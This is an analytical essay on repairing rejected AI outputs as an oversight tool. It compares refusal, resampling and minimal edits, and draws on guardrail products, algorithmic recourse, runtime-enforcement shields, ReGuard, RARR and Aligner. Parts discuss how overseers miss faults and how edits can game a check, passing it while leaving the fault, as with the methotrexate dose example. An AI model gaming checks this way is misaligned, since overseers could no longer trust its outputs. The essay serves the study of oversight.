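# Minimal-edit repair of model outputs as a tool for oversight

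## What can be done with an output that fails a check

Minimal-edit repair means changing a rejected AI output just enough that it passes the check it failed. Operators can also withhold the output, or discard it and have the model produce another. Companies that sell safety software for language models already offer repair. Few researchers have directly studied whether repair is safer than generating a new output, so most of the relevant evidence comes from work done for other reasons on automated loan decisions, machine controllers, and models that revise their own answers.

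The *generator* is the model that produces the output. The *overseer* is whatever decides whether the output can be released: a person, a written rule, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes such as "safe" and "unsafe") or another model. The *acceptable set* contains every output that is in fact acceptable. The overseer accepts a different set of outputs, and much of the difficulty with repair comes from the difference between the two sets.

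Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks a clinic how to take methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system. A language model drafts a reply that is correct except for one word. It tells the patient to take 15 mg once a day instead of once a week. The normal weekly dose is 10–15 mg, and taking that amount every day causes severe and sometimes fatal poisoning, according to *Oral methotrexate and risk of unintentional overdose due to medication errors*, a notice from Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines regulator. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies of language models drafting replies to patients, and in the real-world pilots clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it.

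Suppose the overseer is a rule that rejects any message containing both "methotrexate" and "once a day". It catches this draft, but it would accept "15 mg every morning", which is just as dangerous. It would also reject some correct messages to cancer patients, because some cancer treatments require daily methotrexate. The British medicines regulator's bulletin *Methotrexate once weekly for autoimmune diseases* (MHRA, 2020) covers both the cancer and autoimmune uses. The share of bad outputs that an overseer accepts is its *miss rate*, and the share of good outputs that it rejects is its *false alarm rate*. A more capable overseer lowers both rates but doesn't bring them to zero. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), language models that checked clinical notes missed some errors that required reasoning across several sentences to find.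 They also flagged correct sentences, often routine template text, and some of those false alarms led to needless edits.

### From refusal to repair

Once the overseer has rejected the methotrexate draft, the system can refuse to answer. The patient then gets either no reply or a stock message with the clinic's phone number. This keeps the overdose from reaching the patient, but it also withholds the rest of the draft, which was fine.

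*Resampling* means discarding the draft and having the generator produce a new one without the old one as input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the new draft will probably differ. It may have the right frequency, but it may also repeat the error or get something wrong that the old draft had right, so the overseer has to judge the whole text again.

Asking again with feedback uses more of the check's findings. The generator receives a message about the fault, often with the old draft, and writes another version. *RAIL Guard* (2026), a system that scores outputs on eight dimensions of responsible behaviour, contrasts this with "block-and-retry". Its rewriting model is given the dimensions that failed and the reasons, whereas a model that is simply run again gets no information about the failure.

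*Repair* means changing the rejected output until the overseer accepts it, while keeping as much of it as possible. In this example, a program, a person or a model replaces "day" with "week" and changes nothing else. The *edit cost* measures how much the repaired output differs from the original, in this case by one word.

In practice, repair can be hard to distinguish from asking again. The difference is whether anything requires the new version to stay close to the old one. A model that is given the draft letter and told to correct the frequency and change nothing else is repairing it. If the model is told only to write something better, it may return the same letter with one word changed or a different letter altogether.

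### A setting in existing software

Guardrails AI makes a library of output checks called validators. Each has an `on_fail` parameter, which the engineer sets to choose what happens when an output fails. *Validator OnFail Actions* lists eight values for it. *Reask* sends the model an automatic message about the failed criterion and requests a new output. *Fix* changes the output programmatically. *Filter* drops the failing field from structured data and returns the rest, and *refrain* returns nothing. The remaining values let the output through with a log entry, raise a program error, combine a fix with a reask, or run the engineer's own code. The list doesn't include plain resampling, with no message about the failure, though an engineer could build it with custom code.

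The documentation illustrates the settings with a deliberately trivial check, a list of two rude words. If the model produces "damn you!", the *fix* setting deletes the listed word and returns "you!", which passes the check but probably wouldn't help any reader. The sample code also matches the letters wherever they occur, so it would reject "damning evidence" and return "ing evidence". This false alarm leads to a *regression*, which is damage that a repair does to something that was right before.

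Guardrails AI describes a second run of the check only for the combined setting, *fix_reask*, which validates the fixed text and asks the model again if it fails. Only some of the library's validators supply a fix, according to the company's *Use on fail actions*. Its *Error and Remediation* recommends *reask* and *fix* for simple cases and switching to program errors as an application grows more complex, because the engineer can then handle different failures differently.

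Amazon Web Services (AWS) puts more weight on rewriting. Its Bedrock service includes Automated Reasoning checks, which compare an answer with rules from a customer's own documents, such as a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes two steps. Language models first translate the question and answer into the variables of the rules, and they can make mistakes. A logic solver then tests the translated claims against the rules, which is mathematically sound if the translation is right. The checks return findings but don't block answers themselves, so what happens next depends on the customer's application.

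AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends a loop for answers that contradict the rules. The application sends a model the original answer, the finding and the violated rules, asks for a rewrite, and validates the result, typically with a limit of two to five rounds. The sample instruction asks for consistency with the policy and the same helpful tone. It does not ask for the smallest change, so the loop as presented is asking again with feedback, and an engineer who wants repair has to add that instruction. The guidance is also inconsistent about what should happen when the rounds run out. One passage has the application block the answer and show a fallback message, while another allows it to return the best attempt with a warning. I would not call these equivalent when the answer still contains a dangerous error, such as a daily dose of methotrexate.

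A check can also find a wrong output "valid" if the rules leave out a relevant variable. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of someone who claims a right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The check may pass the claim if the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake. Similarly, rules with a variable for the size of a methotrexate dose but none for its frequency would pass 15 mg once a day.

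Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* documents an optional correction feature, still in preview, that is closer to repair in the strict sense. It compares an answer with source documents and changes whatever conflicts with them. In the medical example, the answer names the patient as Kevin, the source has Jane, and the software returns the same sentence with the name corrected. Given a correct record, it could presumably also change a dose from "once a day" to "once a week". But Swissmedic describes a patient whose hospital records wrongly had methotrexate 20 mg once a day instead of once a week. A corrector using that record as its source could write the overdose into a correct draft.

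AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that Bedrock's filters can mask sensitive personal information, replacing a name with the tag {NAME}, instead of blocking the whole text. Masking is available only for this kind of information. Some practitioners prefer blocking. Datadog, a monitoring company, has a security rule that requires blocking rather than masking for highly sensitive data, so that the data stays out of the logs.

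The same options exist when the output is an action. AI agents act through tool calls, which are commands to other software. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) intercept each call and pass it, block it or return corrective feedback, such as a note that a required user ID is missing. *LEANGUARD* (2026) repairs a denied call by trying up to 32 edits in order of preference and returning the first one it can prove acceptable under the policy.

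### The refused loan

Researchers have studied a very similar problem for people subject to automated decisions. *Algorithmic recourse* is a change that a person could make with little effort to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), in which a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The example is based on finding the "closest possible world", meaning the one that differs least from the actual world among all those where the applicant gets the loan.

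Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned this into an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the applicant's present record (income, debts, age and so on), $x'$ a changed record, and $f$ the bank's model. In slightly simplified notation, the task is

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathrm{cost}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = \text{accept} \quad \text{and} \quad x' \in A(x).$$

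The problem is to find the changed record that is easiest to reach, among those that the model would accept and the applicant could reach. The set $A(x)$ contains the possible changes, which can include paying off debt or gaining a doctorate, but not growing younger or losing a doctorate. One hypothetical applicant could win approval by going from five credit cards to three, or by cutting debt from $3,250 to $1,000. If no record meets both conditions, the problem has no solution and the applicant has no recourse against that model. For the linear models that Ustun and colleagues studied, their method can prove that no such record exists.

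Each part has a counterpart in the repair of outputs.

| Part of the problem | Refused loan | Rejected output |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | The applicant's record | The generator's draft |
| $x'$ | A record that would win the loan | The repaired draft |
| $f$ | The bank's model | The overseer |
| cost | The applicant's effort | The edit cost |
| $A(x)$ | Changes within the applicant's power | Edits that the rules of the task permit |
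| No solution | No recourse | No repair, so refuse or resample |

The acceptable set has no row because the formula doesn't include it. The formula requires only that $f$ accepts, not that the applicant will repay the loan or that the dose is right.

The analogy with recourse does not extend to the effort of making the change. In recourse, a person has to carry out the change in the world, over months or years, so a small change spares them effort. A repair program rewrites a text or an action in moments, and replacing a whole letter may be no harder than replacing one word. A small edit therefore needs a different justification, presumably that what survives from the original is worth keeping.

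Changes also spread differently. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) points out that an applicant cannot set a credit score directly, but that the score may rise as a result of regular debt payments. In a letter, changing one sentence does not update the others. If the methotrexate draft goes on to suggest a daily alarm as a reminder, that sentence stays the same after "day" is changed to "week", leaving the patient with two conflicting instructions. Whoever or whatever makes the repair has to find the dependent sentences as well.

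### What recourse research brings to the question

Research on recourse is relevant to whether repairing a rejected output is safer than resampling. Researchers developed it with bank customers in mind, so applying it here is an extrapolation, but they ran into four difficulties that an overseer of language models should also expect.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as a small change. Karimi and colleagues review a range of measures, some of which favour changing few things while others favour keeping every change small, and they find no agreed way to choose. The choice is no easier for text, where replacing "once a day" with "once a week" changes a single word but alters the dose by a factor of seven.

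Repair may also be infeasible. An applicant may be unable to make the change needed for a bank's model to approve them. Similarly, an overseer may require a change that no permitted edit can make. If a draft answers the wrong patient's question, correcting the dose will not fix it.

Gaming is the difficulty that bears most directly on safety. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that screens visitors with a model that predicts Covid infection partly from symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may be let in while still infected. König and colleagues distinguish acceptance, where the prediction changes, from improvement, where the underlying condition changes, and criticise earlier recourse methods for aiming only at acceptance. Applied to outputs, a *genuine repair* removes the fault, while *gaming* gets the overseer's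 approval and leaves the fault in place, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose the clinic's overseer checks only that the weekly total is at most 15 mg. Changing "day" to "week" passes the check. Changing "15" to "2" is just as small an edit and also passes, with a total of 14 mg, but the patient would still be taking a once-weekly drug every day. The formula does not favour the right edit. Karimi and colleagues note that it closely resembles the formula for adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an input that trick a classifier.

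The remaining difficulty is that a repair may not stay valid. The formula treats $f$ as fixed, but banks retrain their models, and *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) notes that retraining can invalidate earlier advice. Gaming makes this worse. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe applicants who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores. The scores then predict repayment less well, so the bank retrains its model and the advice stops working. A clinic that stores a repaired reply as a template faces a similar risk, because a reply that only just passed the old rule may fail the next one.

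## The case for repair

A rejected output is often mostly right, as the methotrexate draft was. Changing "day" to "week" leaves the rest of the letter unchanged, while writing a new draft could introduce errors anywhere in it.

A repair also produces a short diff that a person can read. A clinician can judge a single marked word change in seconds, but has to read a resampled letter from beginning to end. The diff doesn't show sentences that should have changed but didn't, such as the suggestion of a daily alarm.

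Repair can succeed even when the generator rarely produces an acceptable output, because it only needs an acceptable output to exist near the rejected one and a way to find it. Resampling needs $1/p$ draws on average, where $p$ is the probability that a draw is acceptable. If $p$ is one in a thousand, that means a thousand drafts, and the overseer could wrongly accept any of the bad ones. Some systems always return the same output for the same input, so resampling them changes nothing.

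Repair also gives the system something to do when refusing is dangerous. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed. If a safety check blocks the agent's command without replacing it, the car can crash.

The overall case for repair is a reconstruction, drawn mostly from runtime enforcement, the study of programs that monitor another program as it runs and correct what it does. Researchers in that field usually compared correcting a program with stopping it, so their work supports repair over refusal more directly than repair over resampling.

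### From stopping a program to editing it

In 2000, Fred Schneider analysed security monitors that check each action a program is about to take and halt the program before it breaks a policy. In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker modelled this kind of monitor as a *truncation automaton*, an abstract machine that can only cut a sequence of actions short. They then defined three monitors with more powers. A *suppression automaton* can also drop a single action and let the program continue. An *insertion automaton* can add actions or halt the program, but it can't drop anything. An *edit automaton* can halt the program, drop actions and add them.

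Ligatti and colleagues judge all of these by two principles. *Soundness* means that every sequence the monitor releases obeys the policy. *Transparency* means that the monitor leaves valid sequences alone, or at least preserves their meaning. If $\sigma$ is the program's sequence of actions, $\sigma'$ the sequence that the monitor releases and $P$ the policy, then

$$\text{soundness: } P(\sigma') \text{ always holds} \qquad \text{transparency: if } P(\sigma) \text{, then } \sigma' \cong \sigma$$

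where $\cong$ means "has the same effect as". A monitor that never released anything would be sound, because an empty sequence breaks no rules. Transparency excludes it.

Suppose software agents buy apples in a market, and the policy is that an agent must pay for as many apples as it takes, either before or after taking them. An agent takes three apples. If a truncation automaton lets the action through, the agent may never pay. If it halts the agent, it may spoil a valid purchase, because the agent might have paid next. A suppression automaton has the same problem. An edit automaton holds the action back until the agent pays, then releases both actions together. If the agent does something else first, the automaton issues a warning and cancels the purchase.

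Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any checkable policy on finite sequences by holding actions back until the sequence so far is valid. This result is less useful for repair than it sounds, because when a sequence is invalid, the automaton releases the longest valid beginning and discards the rest. Applied to the methotrexate letter, it could send the patient a text that stops just before the word "day".

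Holding actions back also takes time. A monitor can hold a clinic's letter until it is complete, but a monitor on a car's steering has to release each valid action before it sees the next one. When a monitor has to do this and the program can act in any order, all four kinds of automaton can enforce exactly the same policies, namely those where nothing the program does later can undo a violation.

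Soundness and transparency do not determine how a monitor should change an invalid sequence. *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) uses the example of a policy that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program opens and closes several files but leaves the last one open. The monitor could close that file, or remove the opening and everything the program then did with the file. It would still be sound and transparent if it also deleted the work on all the other files, or replaced the whole sequence with an unrelated valid one.

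Taleb and colleagues split the monitor's job into three stages. The first generates every change that the monitor may make, the second removes the results that break the policy, and the third ranks the rest by a preference that the user supplies. Suppose a program reads a secret file and then sends data without logging this. The monitor could stop the program before it sends, add the log entry, or suppress either the read or the send. All of these satisfy the policy, so if the monitor should make the smallest change, the user has to specify that separately.

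### Shields

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) designed monitors for hardware, which can't pause while a monitor waits to see what comes next. Their monitor, called a *shield*, reads a system's inputs and outputs and corrects a wrong output in the same time step. It has to ensure *correctness*, which is another name for soundness, and *minimum deviation*, which means that it changes outputs only if necessary and as little as possible.

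Bloem and colleagues' main example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads may never have a green light at the same time. Both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and for a moment whenever green switches from one road to the other. A shield could satisfy these rules by keeping both lights red forever, but then no traffic would move. The real controller may use sensors, pedestrian buttons and the time of day to keep cars moving, and the rules cover none of this. Bloem and colleagues want the shield to stay close to the controller's outputs so that it preserves good behaviour that nobody has written down.

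This is probably the best argument for small changes, and it also applies to text. The rules for a patient letter may cover doses but not tone, the patient's name or the date of the next appointment. The argument assumes that the parts of the output the rules don't cover are good. Bloem and colleagues trust the systems they want to shield and treat violations as rare. An operator who trusts the generator less has less reason to keep what it wrote.

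The traffic shield was tested on an existing controller with two planted bugs. One bug occasionally switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield inserted a single step with both lights red, then let the controller's outputs through again. The other bug left the farm road's light green when an emergency vehicle approached, and the shield turned that light red. After optimisation, the shield needed only 41 logic gates and five memory elements.

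Bloem and colleagues generate a shield from the rules alone, so it works with any controller, including one whose code is secret or too complex to verify. An inspector only has to certify the shield, or the procedure that produced it. The method doesn't scale easily. On three of nine sets of rules for a more complicated chip component, their tool hadn't finished after an hour. The researchers expect, however, that the critical rules for most systems will be few and simple.

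After a violation, a *k-stabilizing* shield may depart from the system's outputs for at most $k$ consecutive steps, counting the step of the violation. The traffic shield has $k = 1$. If the system breaks a rule again during a recovery longer than one step, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its outputs close to the system's.

A k-stabilizing shield limits how long a correction lasts, but not how large it is. If the controller turns both traffic lights green, the shield can turn one or both of them red, and either correction counts as one step of deviation. The shield can therefore deviate for the shortest possible time without making the smallest possible edit.

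### A correction that never ends

For some policies no finite $k$ is possible. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a system with two outputs, $o_1$ and $o_2$, each either on or off. The policy allows two patterns: either $o_1$ is on and $o_2$ is off at every step, or $o_1$ is off at every step. If the system begins with both outputs on, it fits neither pattern, so the shield has to correct it, and the correction permanently commits the shield to one pattern.

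| Shield's first correction | What the shield must output from then on | What the system may produce from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Turn $o_2$ off | $o_1$ on, $o_2$ off | $o_1$ off |
| Turn $o_1$ off | $o_1$ off | $o_1$ on, $o_2$ off |

In both rows, the system makes one mistake and then follows a pattern the policy would have allowed from the start. The shield still has to override every later output, because changing patterns would break the policy. Counting edits doesn't help the shield choose a correction, since each possible correction changes a single output. Choosing well would require knowing in advance which pattern the system was going to follow.

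*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in drone mission planning. In its example, a drone has to leave a restricted zone within two steps. The planning software commands it to stay, so the shield sends it to a neighbouring location. The planner keeps issuing commands as if the drone had stayed. The next command is for a place the drone can't reach directly from its real position, so the shield has to override that too, and this can continue indefinitely.

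Humphrey and colleagues' solution is an *admissible* shield. Wherever it is possible to limit how long recovery takes, the shield guarantees the shortest limit. Elsewhere it picks the correction that could end soonest if the system's later behavior happens to allow it. For instance, the drone can catch up if the operator tells it to wait at the location where the planner assumes it already is. Admissible shields can be built for the drone missions, where no k-stabilizing shield exists, but they don't guarantee that every correction ends.

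An AI agent could lose track of what has happened in a similar way. If a guardrail changes one of its tool calls without telling the agent, the agent will choose its next call as if the original had run. A single letter to a patient doesn't have this problem, unless the patient replies and the model continues from its original draft.

### Safety filters for language-model agents

A *safety filter*, a device from control theory, judges an action by its consequences. Pandya and colleagues adapted safety filters to language-model agents, which read a text description of the world and act on it step by step.

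The filter starts from a *failure margin*, $\ell(s)$, which measures how far state $s$ is from failure. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cost of the cart. A negative margin means failure has already happened.

The margin alone gives its warning too late. The simulated car in their experiments moves at a constant speed and has a turning radius of 12 metres. If it is driving straight at a wall five metres away, its margin is still five, but nothing can prevent the crash. The *safety value function* takes the future into account. It gives the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does everything it can to stay safe:

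$$V(z) = \max_{\pi} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(s_t)$$

Here $z$ is the agent's internal representation of its situation, $\pi$ ranges over every strategy the agent could follow, and $t$ ranges over all present and future steps. If $V(z)$ is negative, every strategy ends in failure.

The *monitor* applies the same idea to a proposed action $a$. Its score, $Q(z,a)$, is roughly the smallest margin that lies ahead if the agent takes $a$ now and does its best to stay safe afterwards. The *fallback policy* always chooses the action with the highest score. The rule for switching between the agent and the fallback policy is

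$$\text{action taken} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } Q(z,a) > 0 \\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(z,a') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The fallback action need not be the nearest safe one. Suppose an agent proposes to drive straight on, a slight left turn would just clear the obstacle, and a sharp right turn would clear it by more. The filter turns sharply right. Pandya and colleagues call their ideal filter "least-restrictive" because it intervenes only when failure would otherwise become unavoidable, but when it does intervene, it may change the action more than necessary. Strictly speaking, it replaces the action rather than repairing it, whereas some other filters project the proposed action onto the nearest safe one.

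Pandya and colleagues couldn't compute the value function exactly from text, so they trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to approximate it by trial and error in simulators. They call the result ReGuard.

### The driving, shopping and advice experiments

In the driving simulation, a model reads a description of the car's surroundings and chooses to go left, right or straight. ReGuard, steering by itself, reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A filter with access to the true state of the simulation did so in 85.2%. GPT-5, on its minimal reasoning setting, was the best of the general-purpose models at 39.5% without any training for the task, though newer models would probably do better.

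Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to oversee other language-model agents, and it produced the highest success rate with every agent they tried. For comparison, they trained a safety classifier equivalent to LlamaGuard that could only stop the car. The classifier had the lowest failure rate because stopping the car ended the simulation before the crash, but it did not increase the number of cars that reached the goal.

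Giving the classifier a fallback policy didn't help much, even though one of these policies had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered the whole time. The classifier looked only one step ahead, so by the time it rejected an action, it was often too late for the fallback to save the car.

The shopping agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, and the untrained model it is based on succeeded with five. GPT-4o, a much larger model, matched ReGuard with seven. A difference of two carts is weak evidence of improvement, and the tie suggests that a capable generator may not need a filter for this task.

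The driver-assistance experiment is closest to repairing text, because ReGuard has to write a sentence of advice to the driver, who is played by another language model. ReGuard steps in when the driver's intended action has a low score. In one version, the driver heeds advice only if it sounds urgent.

| Driver | Reached goal alone | Reached goal with ReGuard | Failed alone | Failed with ReGuard | Steps with an intervention |
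|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

ReGuard more than halved the ordinary driver's failures, but Pandya and colleagues had put the correct steering action in ReGuard's prompt. The experiment therefore tests whether ReGuard can persuade a driver, not whether it can find the safe action. In a separate test, where the adviser gave advice at every step, the untrained base model also had the correct action in its prompt. It did almost as well as ReGuard with the ordinary driver (82.4% against 84.9%), but the gap was wider with the driver who needed urgency (42.9% against 53.3%).

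ReGuard also intervened at most steps, so it can't have preserved much of what the driver intended. Language models trained only for a safety score easily start producing gibberish, so Pandya and colleagues kept ReGuard's advice readable by blending its word choices with those of the original model. A model trained to repair letters for safety alone would probably have the same problem.

### What the guarantees depend on

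A sound monitor enforces the clinic's rule perfectly but still releases any dangerous wording that the rule misses, so the overseer's miss rate carries over to the repaired outputs. False alarms also undermine transparency. If the rule rejects a correct letter to a cancer patient, a repair that changes "day" to "week" introduces a dosing error.

The proofs also require a policy that a machine can check exactly. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, points out that edit automata require whoever writes the policy to specify how to correct violations as well as what to allow. Cassar instead proposes writing the policy as a logical formula and generating the monitor from it automatically. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018), in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, prove that this works for one part of a very expressive logic, using monitors that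 suppress actions. That part can express a rule that a server must answer one request before it accepts another, but there is no agreed way to translate a requirement like "this letter gives sound medical advice" into such a formula.

Ligatti and colleagues list as one limitation that even a precise policy can depend on something the monitor can't see. For example, whether taking methotrexate once a day is an overdose depends on the diagnosis, and an overseer that reads only the draft may not have that information. A monitor may also be unable to insert an action that requires a secret key, or to protect its own code from the program it oversees.

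ReGuard uses a learned value function instead of exact rules, and Pandya and colleagues measured its reliability. In the driving simulation, the function approved 99% of the actions from which ReGuard's fallback policy could still keep the car safe. It caught only 56% of the actions from which the fallback policy went on to fail, and missed the rest because it overestimated the policy's ability to recover. ReGuard has no formal safety guarantee. It works for one fixed definition of failure, and its training needs a simulator that reliably shows what happens after each action. A driving simulator can show a collision, but it is hard to see what could show as reliably how a patient's health changes after they read a letter.

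Parts of a text can still meet these conditions. A clinic can write exact rules for a drug's dose and frequency if the overseer also has the diagnosis, and an operator can do the same for an agent's spending limit or file access. A repair to those parts can come with a proof that it obeys the rules. For the rest of the letter, the case for repair depends on the draft having been mostly right.

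## How language-model outputs are repaired

Exact rules like those of a runtime monitor don't cover most text, so researchers use language models to repair it. A complete repair system has to detect a fault, locate it, propose a change, check the result, and refuse if no version passes.

Many systems described as repair have no firm limit on how much they can change. They only instruct or train a model to keep what it can, so the model may still rewrite the whole text. Some systems enforce a numerical limit, such as a maximum number of changed characters.

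### Editing against evidence

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) is an early system that corrects passages from any text generator. It searches the web for evidence about each claim and changes the claims that the evidence contradicts. PaLM, a large Google language model, does most of the steps, guided by a few worked examples in its prompts.

One of these examples is a passage that says breathing switches between the nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. PaLM first writes questions about the passage's claims, such as how often the nostrils switch. It does this three times, and RARR keeps all the questions because one set may cover a claim that another misses. Google Search returns five pages for each question. A program cuts the pages into four-sentence snippets, and another model picks the most relevant one. In this case, the snippet gives an average of about two hours between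 switches.

Next, PaLM checks whether the passage and the snippet agree. It generates the answer that each implies and compares the two. If they match, the passage stays as it is. If they don't, PaLM identifies the words that need changing and rewrites the passage, here replacing "45 minutes" with "2 hours". The edited passage then goes through the same steps for the next question.

Naming the faulty words first helps keep PaLM from changing the rest. RARR also discards any edit that changes more than 50 characters or half the length of the original text. Gao and colleagues added this limit because the editor occasionally rewrote a passage to resemble the evidence. When RARR discards an edit, the contradicted claim stays in the passage, and the system has no option to refuse instead. Gao and colleagues recommend telling readers which parts remain unsupported.

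They score attribution and preservation separately, because an editor could otherwise get full marks for attribution by replacing the passage with a web page. Attribution is the share of sentences that human raters judge to be fully supported by the evidence. For an original passage $x$ and a revised passage $y$, preservation is

$$\mathrm{Pres}(x,y) = \mathrm{Intent}(x,y) \cdot \max\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(x,y)}{\mathrm{length}(x)},\; 0\right)$$

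$\mathrm{Intent}$ is 1 if raters find that the revision completely preserves the original intent, and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{Lev}$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn $x$ into $y$. Changing "day" to "week" takes four edits, so in a letter of 1,000 characters the revision would score 0.996 if raters found the intent completely preserved.

Gao and colleagues compared RARR with two earlier systems: EFEC, a model trained to correct single sentences; and LaMDA, a dialogue model that revises its replies after a search. The results below are for PaLM's answers to factual questions.

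| Editor | Supported sentences before | Supported sentences after | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% |
| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 21.1% |
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% |

EFEC had the largest share of supported sentences, but often because it cut the passage to one sentence, which is easier to support than several. LaMDA tended to change the style. Neither was designed to preserve the original, so the comparison mostly shows how systems edit without that constraint.

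RARR still left more than half of the sentences unsupported. Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the passages by hand until they judged every sentence to be supported, and their edits scored 88% on preservation. The sample is small, but it suggests that small edits could usually have fixed the passages and that RARR failed to find them. Gao and colleagues suspect that better searches would help most.

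RARR also made some passages worse. One correctly stated that a television series had aired on NBC. RARR found a page promoting the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV. Another passage stated that Homer Simpson has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four but left the conclusion unchanged. The methotrexate letter would have the same problem if a repair left its daily alarm unchanged.

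The agreement check prevents some of this damage. When Gao and colleagues removed it, the editor revised the passage for every snippet it received. One passage stated that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The snippet said only that ballast water from ships is a major route for invasive species, but the editor changed the passage to say that ballast water had brought the starfish. With the check in place, RARR made no edit to 90% of the factual answers that already had nearly complete support, but it edited the other 10%, which had little to gain.

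### Training a model to correct

RARR needs a claim that it can look up, but an insult or a set of dangerous instructions may contain no false claim. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a small model to turn answers into better ones. The model works on the text alone, so an operator can place it after any generator, including one whose parameters are secret.

The training data consists of questions, original answers and corrected answers. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators wrote the corrections, following principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and they kept any original answer that already met these principles. If $x$ is the question, $y_o$ the original answer, $y_c$ the corrected answer and $\mu_\phi$ the Aligner model, training minimises

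$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\right]$$

In other words, training raises the probability that Aligner produces the corrected answer when it receives the question and the original answer.

Ji and colleagues trained their correction model in two stages. They first used part of the data with the original answer as the target, so that the model learned to copy, and then switched to the corrected answers. Starting with copying improved the final results. It also helps explain why a model with two or seven billion parameters can correct the answers of a much larger one, since most of the answer is already written.

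The formula has no term that penalizes edits, so how close Aligner stays to the original answer depends on how close the corrections in its training data were to theirs. Every answer passes through Aligner, which may copy, adjust or rewrite it, with no separate overseer.

Ji and colleagues identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to correcting rather than copying. When they strengthened or weakened this pattern, the amount of editing changed almost linearly. An operator might be able to use this to keep edits small, although that wouldn't make the edits correct.

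The seven-billion-parameter Aligner improved helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% across 11 generators and two sets of safety questions. The paper's abstract gives a helpfulness figure of 68.9%, but that is the average for two separate datasets of ordinary dialogue. The gains were uneven, and Llama2-70B-Chat's answers became 6.6% less helpful on one of the safety sets. Some of the improvement in helpfulness came from adding information to answers that had been too cautious, which may be useful but goes beyond removing a fault from a rejected answer.

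### Critique and revision by the same model

A model can also revise its own answers without extra training. In Self-Refine, a method by Madaan and colleagues, the model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and uses that feedback to write a better version, with a different prompt for each step. The feedback and revision steps repeat until the model finds nothing left to fix or the loop reaches a set limit.

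Like the loop that AWS recommends, this method counts as asking again with feedback, because nothing limits the size of the change. Here the model also checks its own output, so if it doesn't know the right dose of methotrexate, it may not notice a wrong one.

Ji and colleagues compared Aligner with two methods of this type. One used the prompts from Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles, and the other was Self-Critique. The table shows the change in harmlessness for three of the generators.

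| Generator | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-Critique | Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +9.7% | +15.3% | +26.9% |
| Beaver-7B | +7.7% | −11.6% | +9.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | +27.4% | +11.1% | +19.5% |

Aligner did best with GPT-4 and Beaver-7B, although Constitutional AI prompts and self-critique both improved GPT-4's helpfulness more. With Llama2-13B-Chat, the Constitutional AI prompts did better than Aligner. Beaver-7B had already had safety training, and self-critique made its answers more harmful. A separate corrector therefore has an advantage in some cases, but Ji and colleagues' results don't support their general conclusion that Aligner outperforms these methods.

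### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner corrects an answer only after it is complete, whereas *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects each sentence as the answer is written. The generator writes one sentence, a small model copies or rewrites it, and the generator continues from the corrected text. This repeats until the answer ends or reaches a maximum length.

Correcting an output while it is being generated could solve the problem of sentences that depend on corrected text. If the corrector changes "once a day" to "once a week" before the generator writes the sentence about a reminder, the generator would probably suggest a weekly alarm.

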